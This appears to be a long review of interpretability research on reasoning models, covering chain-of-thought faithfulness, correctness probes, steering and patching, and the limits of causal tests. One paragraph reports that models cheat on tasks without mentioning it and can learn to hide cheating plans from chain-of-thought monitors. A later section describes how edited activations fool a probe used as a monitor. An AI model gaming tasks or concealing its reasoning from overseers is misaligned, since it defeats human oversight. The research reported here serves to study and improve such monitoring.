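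A model might get the right answer despite faulty reasoning because it has memorised the problem, or because it ignores its reasoning and solves the problem again. Phan and colleagues tested the first explanation with newly written problems and the second by hiding the question, so that the model saw only the faulty reasoning. Silent correction persisted in both tests, so neither explanation covers every case.

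### A direction for doubt

To find the mechanism, Phan and colleagues compared two runs on each of 1,000 questions. Both ended in the right answer, but one had a planted error in its reasoning. They averaged the activations over the words of the final answer and computed

v = average of [h(planted error) − h(normal)]

They call v the critique vector. When they read it with the logit lens, the top tokens for Qwen3-4B included "wrongly" and "Nope", and those for the 32-billion-parameter R1 model included "Wait" and "however". They propose that the model detects the error internally, and that this signal leads it to correct the answer without writing that it has done so.

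Adding v to the activations made the models better at finding mistakes in other people's solutions, by about 5 percentage points on one test, and subtracting it made them worse. On GSM8K problems with planted errors, adding v raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. The benefits were smaller and less consistent on ordinary problems. Qwen3-4B improved from 57.7% to 62.9% on GSM8K, but the 14-billion-parameter R1 model fell from 71.3% to 70.3%.

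The steering results show that this direction affects how readily a model finds and repairs errors. They are weaker evidence that it explains silent correction in particular, because models also begin open corrections with "Wait" and "however". The direction may represent doubt in general, while something else determines whether the model writes that doubt down.

Silent correction is also much rarer when nobody plants an error. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model's own reasoning went wrong on 17.5% of GSM8K questions, and its final answer was right in only about one in nine of those cases. Presumably a model seldom makes mistakes that it can easily recognise, such as 3 + 4 = 6. A planted error may therefore put the model in a situation that rarely arises in ordinary reasoning.

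### When the test changes the computation

Kang and colleagues, at Brown University, studied this problem directly. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers in small steps. For 111 + 435, a typical chain runs

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

The researchers then changed a number in the text, such as changing the second 511 to 611. The model should continue with 641 if it uses the changed number, but should still write 541 if it gets the sum some other way.

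The model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average across 256 problems and five kinds of step. Even when it only had to copy the final sum from the line before, it copied the altered number about half the time. Otherwise it gave the original answer, which it got from somewhere other than that line.

When allowed to continue freely after an alteration, the model did one of four things. The researchers labelled 60 continuations by hand, and a language model labelled all 3,072.

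| After the altered step, the model … | By hand | By language model |
|---|---|---|
| pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| added a step that cancelled the error | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| kept the error but gave the right answer | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The cancelled errors look most like rationalisation. In 252 + 175, the altered step added 500, and the model then subtracted 325 to reach the correct answer, 427. Nobody would add 175 that way without already knowing the answer. The open corrections are harder to interpret, because the model may have detected either that the step was wrong or that it didn't lead to an answer the model already had.

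The results so far suggest that the model only partly uses its written steps, but it may rely on them in normal operation and stop doing so because they contain an error. Kang and colleagues tested this on the second addition, where the model had followed the altered number only 21.1% of the time. They recorded the attention weights during unaltered sums, then forced those weights onto the runs with altered numbers. The model now followed the altered number 73.3% of the time. When they forced weights from other altered runs onto it as a control, it did so only 14.7% of the time, which shows that the increase depended on using attention from runs without an error and not just on freezing the weights.

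A second experiment fits this account. The researchers left the text unchanged and patched the altered number into the activations at one layer at a time. Patches at layers 5–19 mostly made the model follow the altered number. Earlier patches mostly failed, apparently because later layers could still detect the inconsistency and attend elsewhere. Later patches also failed, probably because the answer was already determined.

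So altering a step can make it look less important than it normally is. The usual test, from Lanham and colleagues onwards, has this weakness, so a low score on it is poor evidence that a model ignores its reasoning. But forcing the attention weights is also an intervention, and it could make the model depend on the text more than it normally would, so 73.3% may not be the natural rate. Kang and colleagues conclude that the chains mix real computation with justification, and that the methods for separating the two can alter the mixture.

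### When a model can't do without the steps

Kang and colleagues chose three-digit addition because a model might manage it without writing anything, which leaves open whether the written steps matter. On harder tasks, a model is more likely to need written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 could answer Greenblatt's four-hop questions reliably only when it reasoned in writing. Filler text did not make its answers reliable, so the content of the reasoning must have contributed to them.

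Emmons and colleagues also argued in 2025 that written steps probably matter more as tasks get harder. Kang and colleagues cite this work but add that each step of a hard problem can still be easy, so a model may work out a particular step internally and write down a justification for it, even if it needs the chain as a whole.

A model may also use the text differently from how a reader would understand it. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on artificial tasks in which models gave right answers after invalid or irrelevant reasoning, and in which training on corrupted reasoning did little harm. Apparently, a model can benefit from writing out reasoning without using the argument in it.

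Another defence is that the alternatives are no better. In a 2024 essay cited by Arcuschin and colleagues, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that people overstate what unfaithful chains of thought mean for AI safety, because other ways of explaining a model have similar problems with faithfulness and are less informative. Interpretability tools failed to improve on the transcript of Qwen3-8B, which gives this argument some support, though the result is for one small model.

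Monitoring a model's chain of thought is more likely to reveal misconduct when the misconduct itself takes reasoning. Hu and colleagues report that models often reveal their plan to cheat on a task when cheating requires several steps and a lot of exploration, but frequently cheat without mentioning it when cheating is simple. Developers can train a model not to write such plans, which reduces cheating in some settings, but too much of this training can teach the model to cheat without writing the plan down.

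## Do models carry signs of their own errors, and can they use them?

Since a convincing chain of thought can end in a wrong answer, researchers have looked for warnings of error in the activations instead. Their usual tool is a correctness probe, a linear probe that separates wrong answers from right ones. They have a model answer a set of questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit w and b in

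P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where h is the activation at one layer and token. They then test the formula on new questions. A probe can also judge a single reasoning step if someone labels the steps.

The standard score is again AUROC, here the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher value than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a score of 0.8 doesn't mean the probe classifies 80% of answers correctly.

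A probe's high score means little if information that is easier to get predicts errors equally well. A model's output probabilities already indicate some uncertainty, and so does its reply when someone asks whether its answer is true. A probe has to outperform both to show that the model encodes more than it expresses. It also has to outperform predictions from the answer's text and from the question alone, since hard questions lead to more errors regardless of what happens in a particular attempt.

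### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that how well a probe detects errors depends heavily on which token it reads. Earlier probes mostly read the last token of the prompt or the response. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best place to read is "Hartford". The table gives AUROCs for Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia, maths, and Winobias, which tests whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to.

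| Method | TriviaQA | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A probe trained on one task rarely beat the output scores on a different kind of task, so there seems to be no single direction that represents falsehood. But within a task, using the probe to choose among 30 sampled responses raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions, mainly those where the model showed no preference for the right answer.

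Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this mismatch into a definition. For one question, they pair every right answer with every wrong one and compute

K = share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher

A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities. They tested about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

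| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

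On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best output-based method. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. However, "knowledge" here means ranking answers against each other. The probe scored even "Volvo Buses" below 50%, so it would have rejected every answer on the list if used to judge them one at a time.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer by hand, and in 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The style of the added answers, which came from a database, seems unlikely to explain this, because the probe was trained only on answers the models wrote. Choosing the probe's top-ranked answer from the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the missing right answers had been among the candidates.

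### Recovering answers from failed runs

A probe is a separate classifier, so its success doesn't show whether the model can use the information. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used patching instead in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve 1,319 school maths problems with written reasoning and saved the activations. They then told the models to give only the final number, and copied one saved activation at a time into the last position of that prompt.

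Without a patch, Llama answered 8.7% of the problems correctly in this mode, compared with 84.6% with written reasoning. At least one patch led to the right answer on 99.5% of the problems, including nearly all of those Llama had got wrong with written reasoning. Qwen's figure was 99.7%.

The near-perfect rate doesn't measure how often a model had found the answer, because one successful patch per problem is enough and a chain of 200 tokens gives over 3,000 to try. On 100 problems, the researchers replaced the activations behind about 65,000 successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% still led to the right answer. That is over 130 successes per problem on average, so random vectors might also score well on the "at least one" measure. The real patches did much better, so the content of the activation clearly matters.

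Most of the successful patches also made the model write out new reasoning, although it had been instructed not to. In one problem, three cats each eat 60 grams of food twice a day, and the question is how long 720 grams will last. Llama's original reasoning left out the number of cats and gave 6 days. A patch from the word "need" made it start again, include all three cats, and reach the correct answer of 2 days. Patches that led to full written reasoning succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for those that led straight to a number. Activations from the first quarter of the chain also worked better than those from the last quarter. The patches often transferred a useful start on the problem, but the model still had to work out the answer.

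In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) give a clearer example of a model failing to output an answer that can be read from its internal activations. They asked Qwen3.5 models logic questions with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown", and compared the probabilities the models gave to each answer. On one set of questions with unfamiliar wording, the 9-billion-parameter model chose "unknown" 999 times out of 1,000 and scored 33%, the same as guessing. A probe trained to read the answer from the model's activations at the position where the answer would begin scored 83% on the same questions, and 97% on questions worded like the probe's training examples.

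The researchers then added a constant to each answer's score:

prediction = the answer y with the highest s(y) + c(y)

Only the differences between the three constants matter, so there are two numbers to set. They chose them to make the three answers about equally common on a separate set of questions, without using the right answers. For one question whose answer was "true", this gave:

| | True | Unknown | False |
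|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | −5.89 | −3.49 | −6.18 |
| Constant added | +3.25 | 0 | +1.55 |
| Score after | −2.64 | −3.49 | −4.63 |

On ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles in English, the correction raised accuracy from 33% to 65% for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 68% for the 9-billion one. Across four sets of questions, most gains for these two models were between 9 and 34 points. Setting the constants with 25 unlabelled examples worked nearly as well as with 1,000.

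Balancing the answers can't produce such gains by itself, because shuffling the corrected answers among the questions would return accuracy to about 33%. The gains also held on questions that a word-counting classifier got wrong, so word overlap between the premises and the conclusion doesn't explain them. The information had therefore reached the model's output scores, where a constant preference for "unknown" hid it. The correction also worked on OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, but not on two Pythia models. It requires knowing roughly how common each answer should be, and Yan and colleagues describe it as a diagnosis that doesn't identify the components responsible.

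### A warning in the first step

The preceding studies mostly concern the choice of a final answer, but Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked whether activations reveal that a chain of reasoning is going wrong, and whether that information can be used to correct it. They trained probes on one written solution to each of 100 competition maths problems and tested them on 200 others. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC at the end of the solution was 0.95, compared with 0.82 for agreement among five sampled solutions and 0.67 for the model's stated confidence.

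The model rated its confidence at 4.87 out of 5 on average when it was right and 4.55 when it was wrong. In one wrong solution, it calculated that a herd gives 260 litres of milk a day, then multiplied by 30 to get the weekly total. It rated its confidence at 5, while the probe estimated a 93% chance of error.

The signal appeared early in the solution. In a sample of 89 solutions, a probe on the first step alone scored 0.79, almost as high as the 0.80 for the whole solution. Because the sample is small, the range of uncertainty is wide, from 0.63 to 0.84. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between right and wrong solutions instead grew from step to step.

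Results also varied by model. On the held-out problems, the probe scored 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. It scored 0.98 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but that score comes from cross-validation on the 100 training problems.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal in four ways:

- They steered the model away from the probe's "error" direction while it wrote.
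- They sampled up to 12 solutions and kept the one the probe rated least likely to be wrong.
- They used the probe to flag likely errors and asked the model to revise its solution.
- They took activations from a correct solution and patched them into a new attempt at the same problem.

The table shows accuracies from these experiments. The starting points differ because the experiments used different sets of problems.

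| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering: none / best / worst | 53% / 56% / 47% | 60% / 64% / 60% |
| One of 12 solutions: random / probe's choice / most common answer | 56% / 62% / 75% | 72% / 70% / 75% |
| Revising every solution: before / after | 60% / 57% | 70% / 67% |
| Blending in half of a correct activation: before / after | 65% / 0% | 33% / 7% |

At least one of the 12 solutions was right for 88% of problems with the smaller model and 91% with the larger one, so better selection could have helped a lot. Even when the researchers asked for revisions only of solutions that were actually wrong, accuracy rose by just 1 point. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, meaning that it can help detect errors but can't correct them.

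### Error or difficulty?

This probe scored 0.95, yet it was worse than a simple majority vote at choosing among solutions. Differences in difficulty between problems could explain both results. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem and a hard one ten times each, succeeding nine times on the easy one and once on the hard one. A probe that gave every attempt at the easy problem the same high score, and every attempt at the hard one the same low score, would get an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. But it couldn't help choose among the ten attempts at either problem, because they would all have the same score.

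Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as

AUROC = λ × AUROC(same problem) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(different problems)

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same problem. In the toy example λ is 0.18, and a probe for difficulty scores 0.5 on those pairs. In a test with one attempt per problem, λ is zero, so even a very high AUROC can't show that the probe detects anything about the attempt itself.

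To test how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts success, Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions succeeded from whether the model's other attempts at the same problem had. This predictor scored 0.873 without using the solution itself. Bulut also reconstructed an earlier study's probe, which used a 7-billion-parameter R1 model's activations after only four tokens of reasoning. The probe scored 0.849 across problems. Among attempts at the same problem, tested on 22 problems with 256 attempts each, it scored 0.496, no better than chance.

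Probes can predict whether a model will succeed before it has written anything. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, a 2026 study of programming tasks, a probe scored 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. Since there is no error yet, the probe must be detecting something about the task or the model's chances. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) suggests that the difficulty probes detect is partly specific to the model, and *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that probes could rank the difficulty of competition problems much as people do, with a correlation of 0.88.

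Yuan and colleagues controlled for difficulty by sampling five solutions to each of 50 problems and comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had solutions of both kinds. In the four ordinary models, wrong solutions got error scores 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations higher than right ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54 to 0.69 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. In the R1 model, which had 14 such problems, right solutions got the higher error scores. The probe probably detects something about individual solutions, but far less than an AUROC of 0.95 would imply.

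Other tests that compare answers to the same question also find a signal. Gekhman and colleagues' measure compares only answers to one question, so neither difficulty nor topic can explain its results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared 73 pairs of right and wrong responses to the same questions and found an AUROC of 0.74. But in a second set of pairs, the right response stated its answer later 78% of the time, and the signal varied with this timing. Bulut also found a weak signal within problems, using a probe trained in a way suited to finding it. That signal came mostly from three problems, and in two of them the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones.

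The remaining possible explanation is style. Yuan and colleagues used a classifier based on word frequencies as a comparison, and it scored 0.59 on the first step. Such a classifier can't check a calculation, so the error could still have been visible in the text despite the classifier's failure. In the milk solution, for example, any reader can see the mistake of treating a week as 30 days.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters against a stronger text baseline, which used 11 features such as how often the model checked its work and where the answer appeared. The baseline scored 0.78 and 0.77, while the probe scored 0.81 on both models. The activations added some information, but the gain was smaller than the 0.05 margin the researchers had set in advance.

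They also sampled many continuations from points along each failed solution to find out how it had failed. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe rated the failed solution as probably right 81% of the time when a single step had made a solvable problem unrecoverable, and 47% of the time when another attempt from the same point could still have succeeded. A probe trained differently missed the second kind of failure more often than the first, so a probe's training affects which errors it catches.

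### Did the signal fail, or the intervention?

If the probe's direction mostly represents difficulty, it isn't surprising that steering along it did little. Making an activation look as though it came from an easy problem doesn't make the problem easier. But the steering may also have been a poor test. It used

h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. With α = 1, this removes the direction. With α = 8, it reverses the activation's component along ŵ and makes it seven times as large, which could easily disrupt other computations. The best direction for reading a feature can also differ from the one along which the network writes it, as Garg and colleagues showed. And in the simplified code that Yuan and colleagues published, the probe learns from rescaled activations while the steering acts on unscaled ones, so the push may not even follow the direction the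 probe reads.

The patching result is even harder to interpret because blending two solutions' activations made the output incoherent, and a model that can't write coherent text will fail whether or not the error signal has any causal role. Patching in activations from written reasoning doesn't have to be so disruptive, as Mehrafarin and colleagues showed by replacing one activation just before the model began to answer. In the 7-billion-parameter model, subtracting the error direction in the patching experiment raised accuracy from 33% to 47%, though on few problems.

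Better controls could separate these explanations. Researchers could steer equally hard in random directions to measure how much damage steering itself does. They could derive the direction from right and wrong attempts at the same problem, so that it doesn't reflect differences in problem difficulty. They could also check that steering changes a behaviour known to depend on the signal before testing whether it improves answers. Phan and colleagues' critique vector, which came from matched runs with and without a planted error, helped models repair such errors. The four failures are therefore stronger evidence against these particular interventions than against any causal role for an error signal.

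Steering can't explain the selection result. One possible cause is that the probe was trained on a single solution per problem, whereas Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on right and wrong answers to the same question. That can't be the whole explanation, because Orgad and colleagues also trained their probe on one answer per question, and it still improved selection. Another possible cause is that long solutions may be harder to judge than short answers.

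Repairing a solution also requires knowing where it went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues trained probes to find the step that made a solution unrecoverable. The baseline was a rule that used only the solution's length, since these steps tend to come about 70–75% of the way through. In the smaller model, the probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of several probes did slightly better in one of two set-ups, and the labels were noisy, so the activations may contain more information than these probes could extract.

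### Training a model on the signal

A signal can be useful even if the model doesn't act on it. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) used probes on intermediate answers to stop a model's reasoning once it had probably found the right one, which saved tokens. Without this intervention, the models often kept checking answers that were already correct. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions methods that use internal signals as rewards in training.

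Yuan and colleagues suggest that training might close the gap, but they did not test this. The most detailed attempt at such training deals with factual claims rather than reasoning. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3 12B to find claims in its answers and estimate whether each was false. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. When a probe flagged a claim, the researchers asked Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewarded the good ones. During training, these reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma couldn't raise its score by changing its own activations.

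The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Corrections and retractions themselves accounted for 13 percentage points of the reduction. Another 35 points came from inserting these corrections and retractions while Gemma was still writing the answer, which made its later claims more accurate. The remaining 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Adding the same monitoring and inserted corrections to the original model, without reinforcement learning, reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%.

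The training therefore taught Gemma to respond better when an outside probe flagged an error. The 10-point part is closer to a model acting on its own error signal, but it could also come from a general habit of making safer claims. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change the signal inside the trained model and see whether the model stopped avoiding or correcting its errors.

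## How do researchers know that a mechanism they describe is the one the model uses?

A probe can detect a model's errors from a signal that the model doesn't use. Researchers usually try to rule this out by removing or replacing part of an activation and checking whether the output changes, but these experiments can also mislead.

### A readable date that the model doesn't use

How many days are there between March 15th and June 22nd? The answer is 99. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, asked Gemma 2 2B questions of this kind, and it answered 42% of them correctly. They also trained a probe to read a date from the activations as a position on a circle that represents the year. For day n, the target is

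(cos(2πn/365), sin(2πn/365))

The probe at layer 1 was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.98, but removing the directions it reads lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 points. The researchers then searched the same layer for four directions whose removal would change the answers, and removing those lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%. The table compares several removals, though starting accuracies differed slightly between the experiments.

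| Removed at layer 1 | Accuracy lost (points) | Share of the activation's length removed |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's directions | 0.6 | 2% |
| Four random directions (average) | 0.04 | 4% |
| 50 date-related autoencoder features | 11.5 | 58% |
| Four directions of greatest variation | 18.5 | – |
| Four directions found by the search | 42 | 19% |

In three other models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, removing the directions found by the search lowered performance by 44 to 51 points. Single-digit addition in Gemma showed a similar contrast. A probe decoded the numbers perfectly, but removing its directions did not lower performance, while removing four directions found by the search lowered it by 68 points.

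Fadnavis and colleagues also measured the angle between the probe's directions and those from the search. It was 88°, close to a right angle. That sounds like a striking separation, but random directions are nearly perpendicular too in a space as large as Gemma's, which has 2,304 dimensions. For two random subspaces with k dimensions each in a space of d dimensions, the expected angle is about

arccos √(k/d)

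which is 88.3° for k = 2 and d = 2,304. The probe's directions are therefore no closer to the damaging ones than random directions would be. The angle can't show that the model ignores them, as Fadnavis and colleagues acknowledge, because a direction far from the damaging ones could still affect the answer by another route. The evidence for that comes from the removal.

### A test that an untrained network passes

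The probe's high score is less impressive than it looks, because Fadnavis and colleagues got an R² of 0.956 when they ran the same test on Pythia 1.4B before training. A network with random weights still turns "March" and "June" into different activations, and a probe can learn which time of year goes with each.

In fact, the probe needs little more than the name of the month. A probe that recognised only the month, and always guessed the middle of it, would have an R² of about

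(sin(π/12) / (π/12))² ≈ 0.98

The probe scored roughly that on Gemma at layer 1. Such a score doesn't show that the model has computed where a date falls in the year.

### Directions chosen for the damage they do

The fall to zero is also hard to interpret. Fadnavis and colleagues call their method distributed alignment search. The standard version looks for directions that change the model's answer in a predicted way when researchers swap them between two inputs, but theirs judged directions by what happened after they were removed. The main text describes the search as minimising the model's error, which would favour directions whose removal does little harm. A supplement describes it as "ablation-maximising", and only that description fits the results.

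After the removal, the model's answers no longer began with a whole number. If it had lost only the dates, it would presumably still have guessed numbers, and some guesses would have been right. The model's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer, rose by 69. Picking at random from Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12. The removal therefore damaged the model's answers much more than losing the dates alone would have.

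With the same four directions removed, Gemma still answered 80 addition questions and 80 counting questions perfectly, so the removal did not damage the model in general. The size of the removal doesn't explain the damage either, because taking out the autoencoder features removed three times as much of the activation's length and did less harm. The four directions do something that Gemma needs to answer date questions. They may carry the dates or indicate what kind of answer to give. The autoencoder features most aligned with them at that layer respond to forms of the verb "to be", which fits the second possibility better. Swapping the activation's values along the four directions between two questions would help to decide, because if the directions carry the dates, the model should give each question the other's answer.

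Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on probes alone as safety monitors. They edited activations so that the damaging directions shifted by the equivalent of 71 days while the probe's reading stayed within six days of the true date. The edit required direct access to the activations, which ordinary users don't have. A monitor can still work without detecting the cause of a behaviour, as the sleeper-agent probe did, as long as its signal and the behaviour keep occurring together. The date study shows that a high probe score doesn't guarantee they will keep doing so.

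### Patches that open an unused route

Swapping directions between inputs has a weakness of its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a patch can change the output exactly as predicted by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their smallest example has one input x, three hidden numbers and one output:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

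The output always equals x, which reaches it through h₃. The number h₁ also encodes x, but no later step uses it. The number h₂ is always zero, but changing it could change the output.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in values from a run on x = 5. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output, but patching along the diagonal direction, which combines them equally, does. The runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so the diagonal patch adds 2 to each and turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. A search that judges directions only by their effect on the output could pick the diagonal, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network passes x along it.

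MLP layers can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of only 768 entries, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in neuron space have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in that model, using unfinished sentences. Each sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, mentions John again as the giver of a drink, and stops before naming the recipient, who should be Mary. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use the signal to pick the other name. The MLP at layer 8 seemed to play no significant part, but distributed alignment search found a direction in it that appeared to carry the signal. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference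 for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that the model prefers the wrong name.

| Location | Whole activation | Direction found by search | Same direction, disconnected part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP at layer 8 | −8% | 47% | 14% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 124% | 141% | 128% |

The MLP direction fails two checks. Patching it has a large effect, although patching the whole layer has almost none, and most of that effect disappears when the part of the direction that no later component can read is removed. If the direction carried the signal in normal operation, removing that part would hardly matter. The residual stream direction passes both checks, so Makelov and colleagues don't reject patching, but they want more evidence than a successful patch.

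Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, replied in 2024 that even desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also blamed the reported cases on how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested the directions.

The same mathematics applies to editing facts, since Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, in a layer that never stored the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing doesn't predict where editing works.

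### Components that compensate

Removal can also make an important component look useless. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured such compensation for individual attention heads in Pythia-1B, across a million tokens of text. If a head directly adds 3 points to the score of the right token, but removing it lowers the score by only 1, other components have made up the other 2. Many heads in the later layers showed this self-repair, although it was rarely complete. It also appeared in other model families and sizes.

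When one head takes over from another, it is unclear whether a researcher should attribute the behaviour to the head that produces it in the intact model or to the backup that can produce it alone. Researchers can at least detect the backup by comparing a head's direct contribution with the effect of removing it.

Compensation also makes the negative result for the date probe less conclusive. Gemma may have lost only 0.6 points because it never uses the probe's directions, or because it can recover the date from the rest of the activation.

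### Several mechanisms that fit

Even when an intervention works as intended, its result can fit more than one mechanism. Méloux and colleagues showed this in 2025 with networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

Makelov and colleagues' toy network has this ambiguity too. If a researcher rotates its three hidden numbers into new coordinates, the misleading diagonal and h₃ swap roles, so the hidden layer alone gives no basis for calling either one the real route. The choice is less arbitrary in a transformer, because such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

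In the date study, repeated searches agreed fairly well. Five searches from different starting points found sets of four directions that were 12° to 34° apart, and removing any one of these sets left accuracy at 2% or less. When Fadnavis and colleagues searched for six directions, the solutions differed much more. The researchers think each solution contained the same four useful directions plus two arbitrary ones. Someone who ran the six-direction search only once could not have told which directions were useful.

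Two methods for finding the attention heads involved agreed less. One looked for heads that link dates 30 or 61 days apart, roughly one or two months, and the other estimated each head's effect on the answer. Only six heads ranked in the top 24 by both methods, and chance alone would give about three, though the paper describes the methods as converging.

### Limits of autoencoders and attribution graphs

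Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, but with different random starting weights, shared only about 30% of their features. They treat the set of features an autoencoder finds as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

In another 2025 study, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that classifiers built on autoencoder features did better than ordinary probes, which are simpler, on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. They included conditions where the features might have been expected to help, such as scarce or mislabelled training data. In the date study, Fadnavis and colleagues removed 15 features one at a time, and 14 of them barely changed the model's loss.

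Attribution graphs, which are built from similar features, gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. Even in those cases, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In *Circuit Tracing*, the stand-in model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. To make a graph match the original model's output on a particular prompt, the researchers add error terms for whatever the features leave out, but nobody knows what these terms represent.

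Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million parameters, and the largest model in the date study has 9 billion. Even the Claude models behind the attribution graphs and the main Jacobian lens experiments date from 2024 and 2025. Outside researchers can't repeat such tests on the strongest models of late 2026 if the developers keep the weights private.

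Trends among small models don't establish what happens in large ones. Fadnavis and colleagues say that the split between readable and damaging directions becomes sharper in larger models. Their measure divides the damage from removing the chosen directions by the damage from removing random ones. In the two largest models, removing random directions did no measurable damage, so the ratio grew without limit, while the damage from removing the chosen directions stayed at around 45 to 50 points.

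### Forecasting answers to unfamiliar inputs

Many descriptions can fit behaviour that researchers have already seen, so a stricter test is whether a description predicts behaviour they haven't seen. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried this on Llama 3 8B with five tasks, including the one about Mary and John. They took algorithms proposed in earlier work and used the standard, swap-based form of distributed alignment search to locate their variables in the model. In the Mary-and-John task, the key variable is whether the right name came first or second.

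To forecast whether the model will get a new prompt right, they copy this variable from the new prompt into several prompts that the model has already answered correctly. If the new prompt calls for the first name, the model should now give the first name in each of the old ones. The forecast is

score = share of patches that give the expected answer

If nine out of ten patches work, the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that the model isn't applying its usual method to the new prompt, so its answer is less likely to be right.

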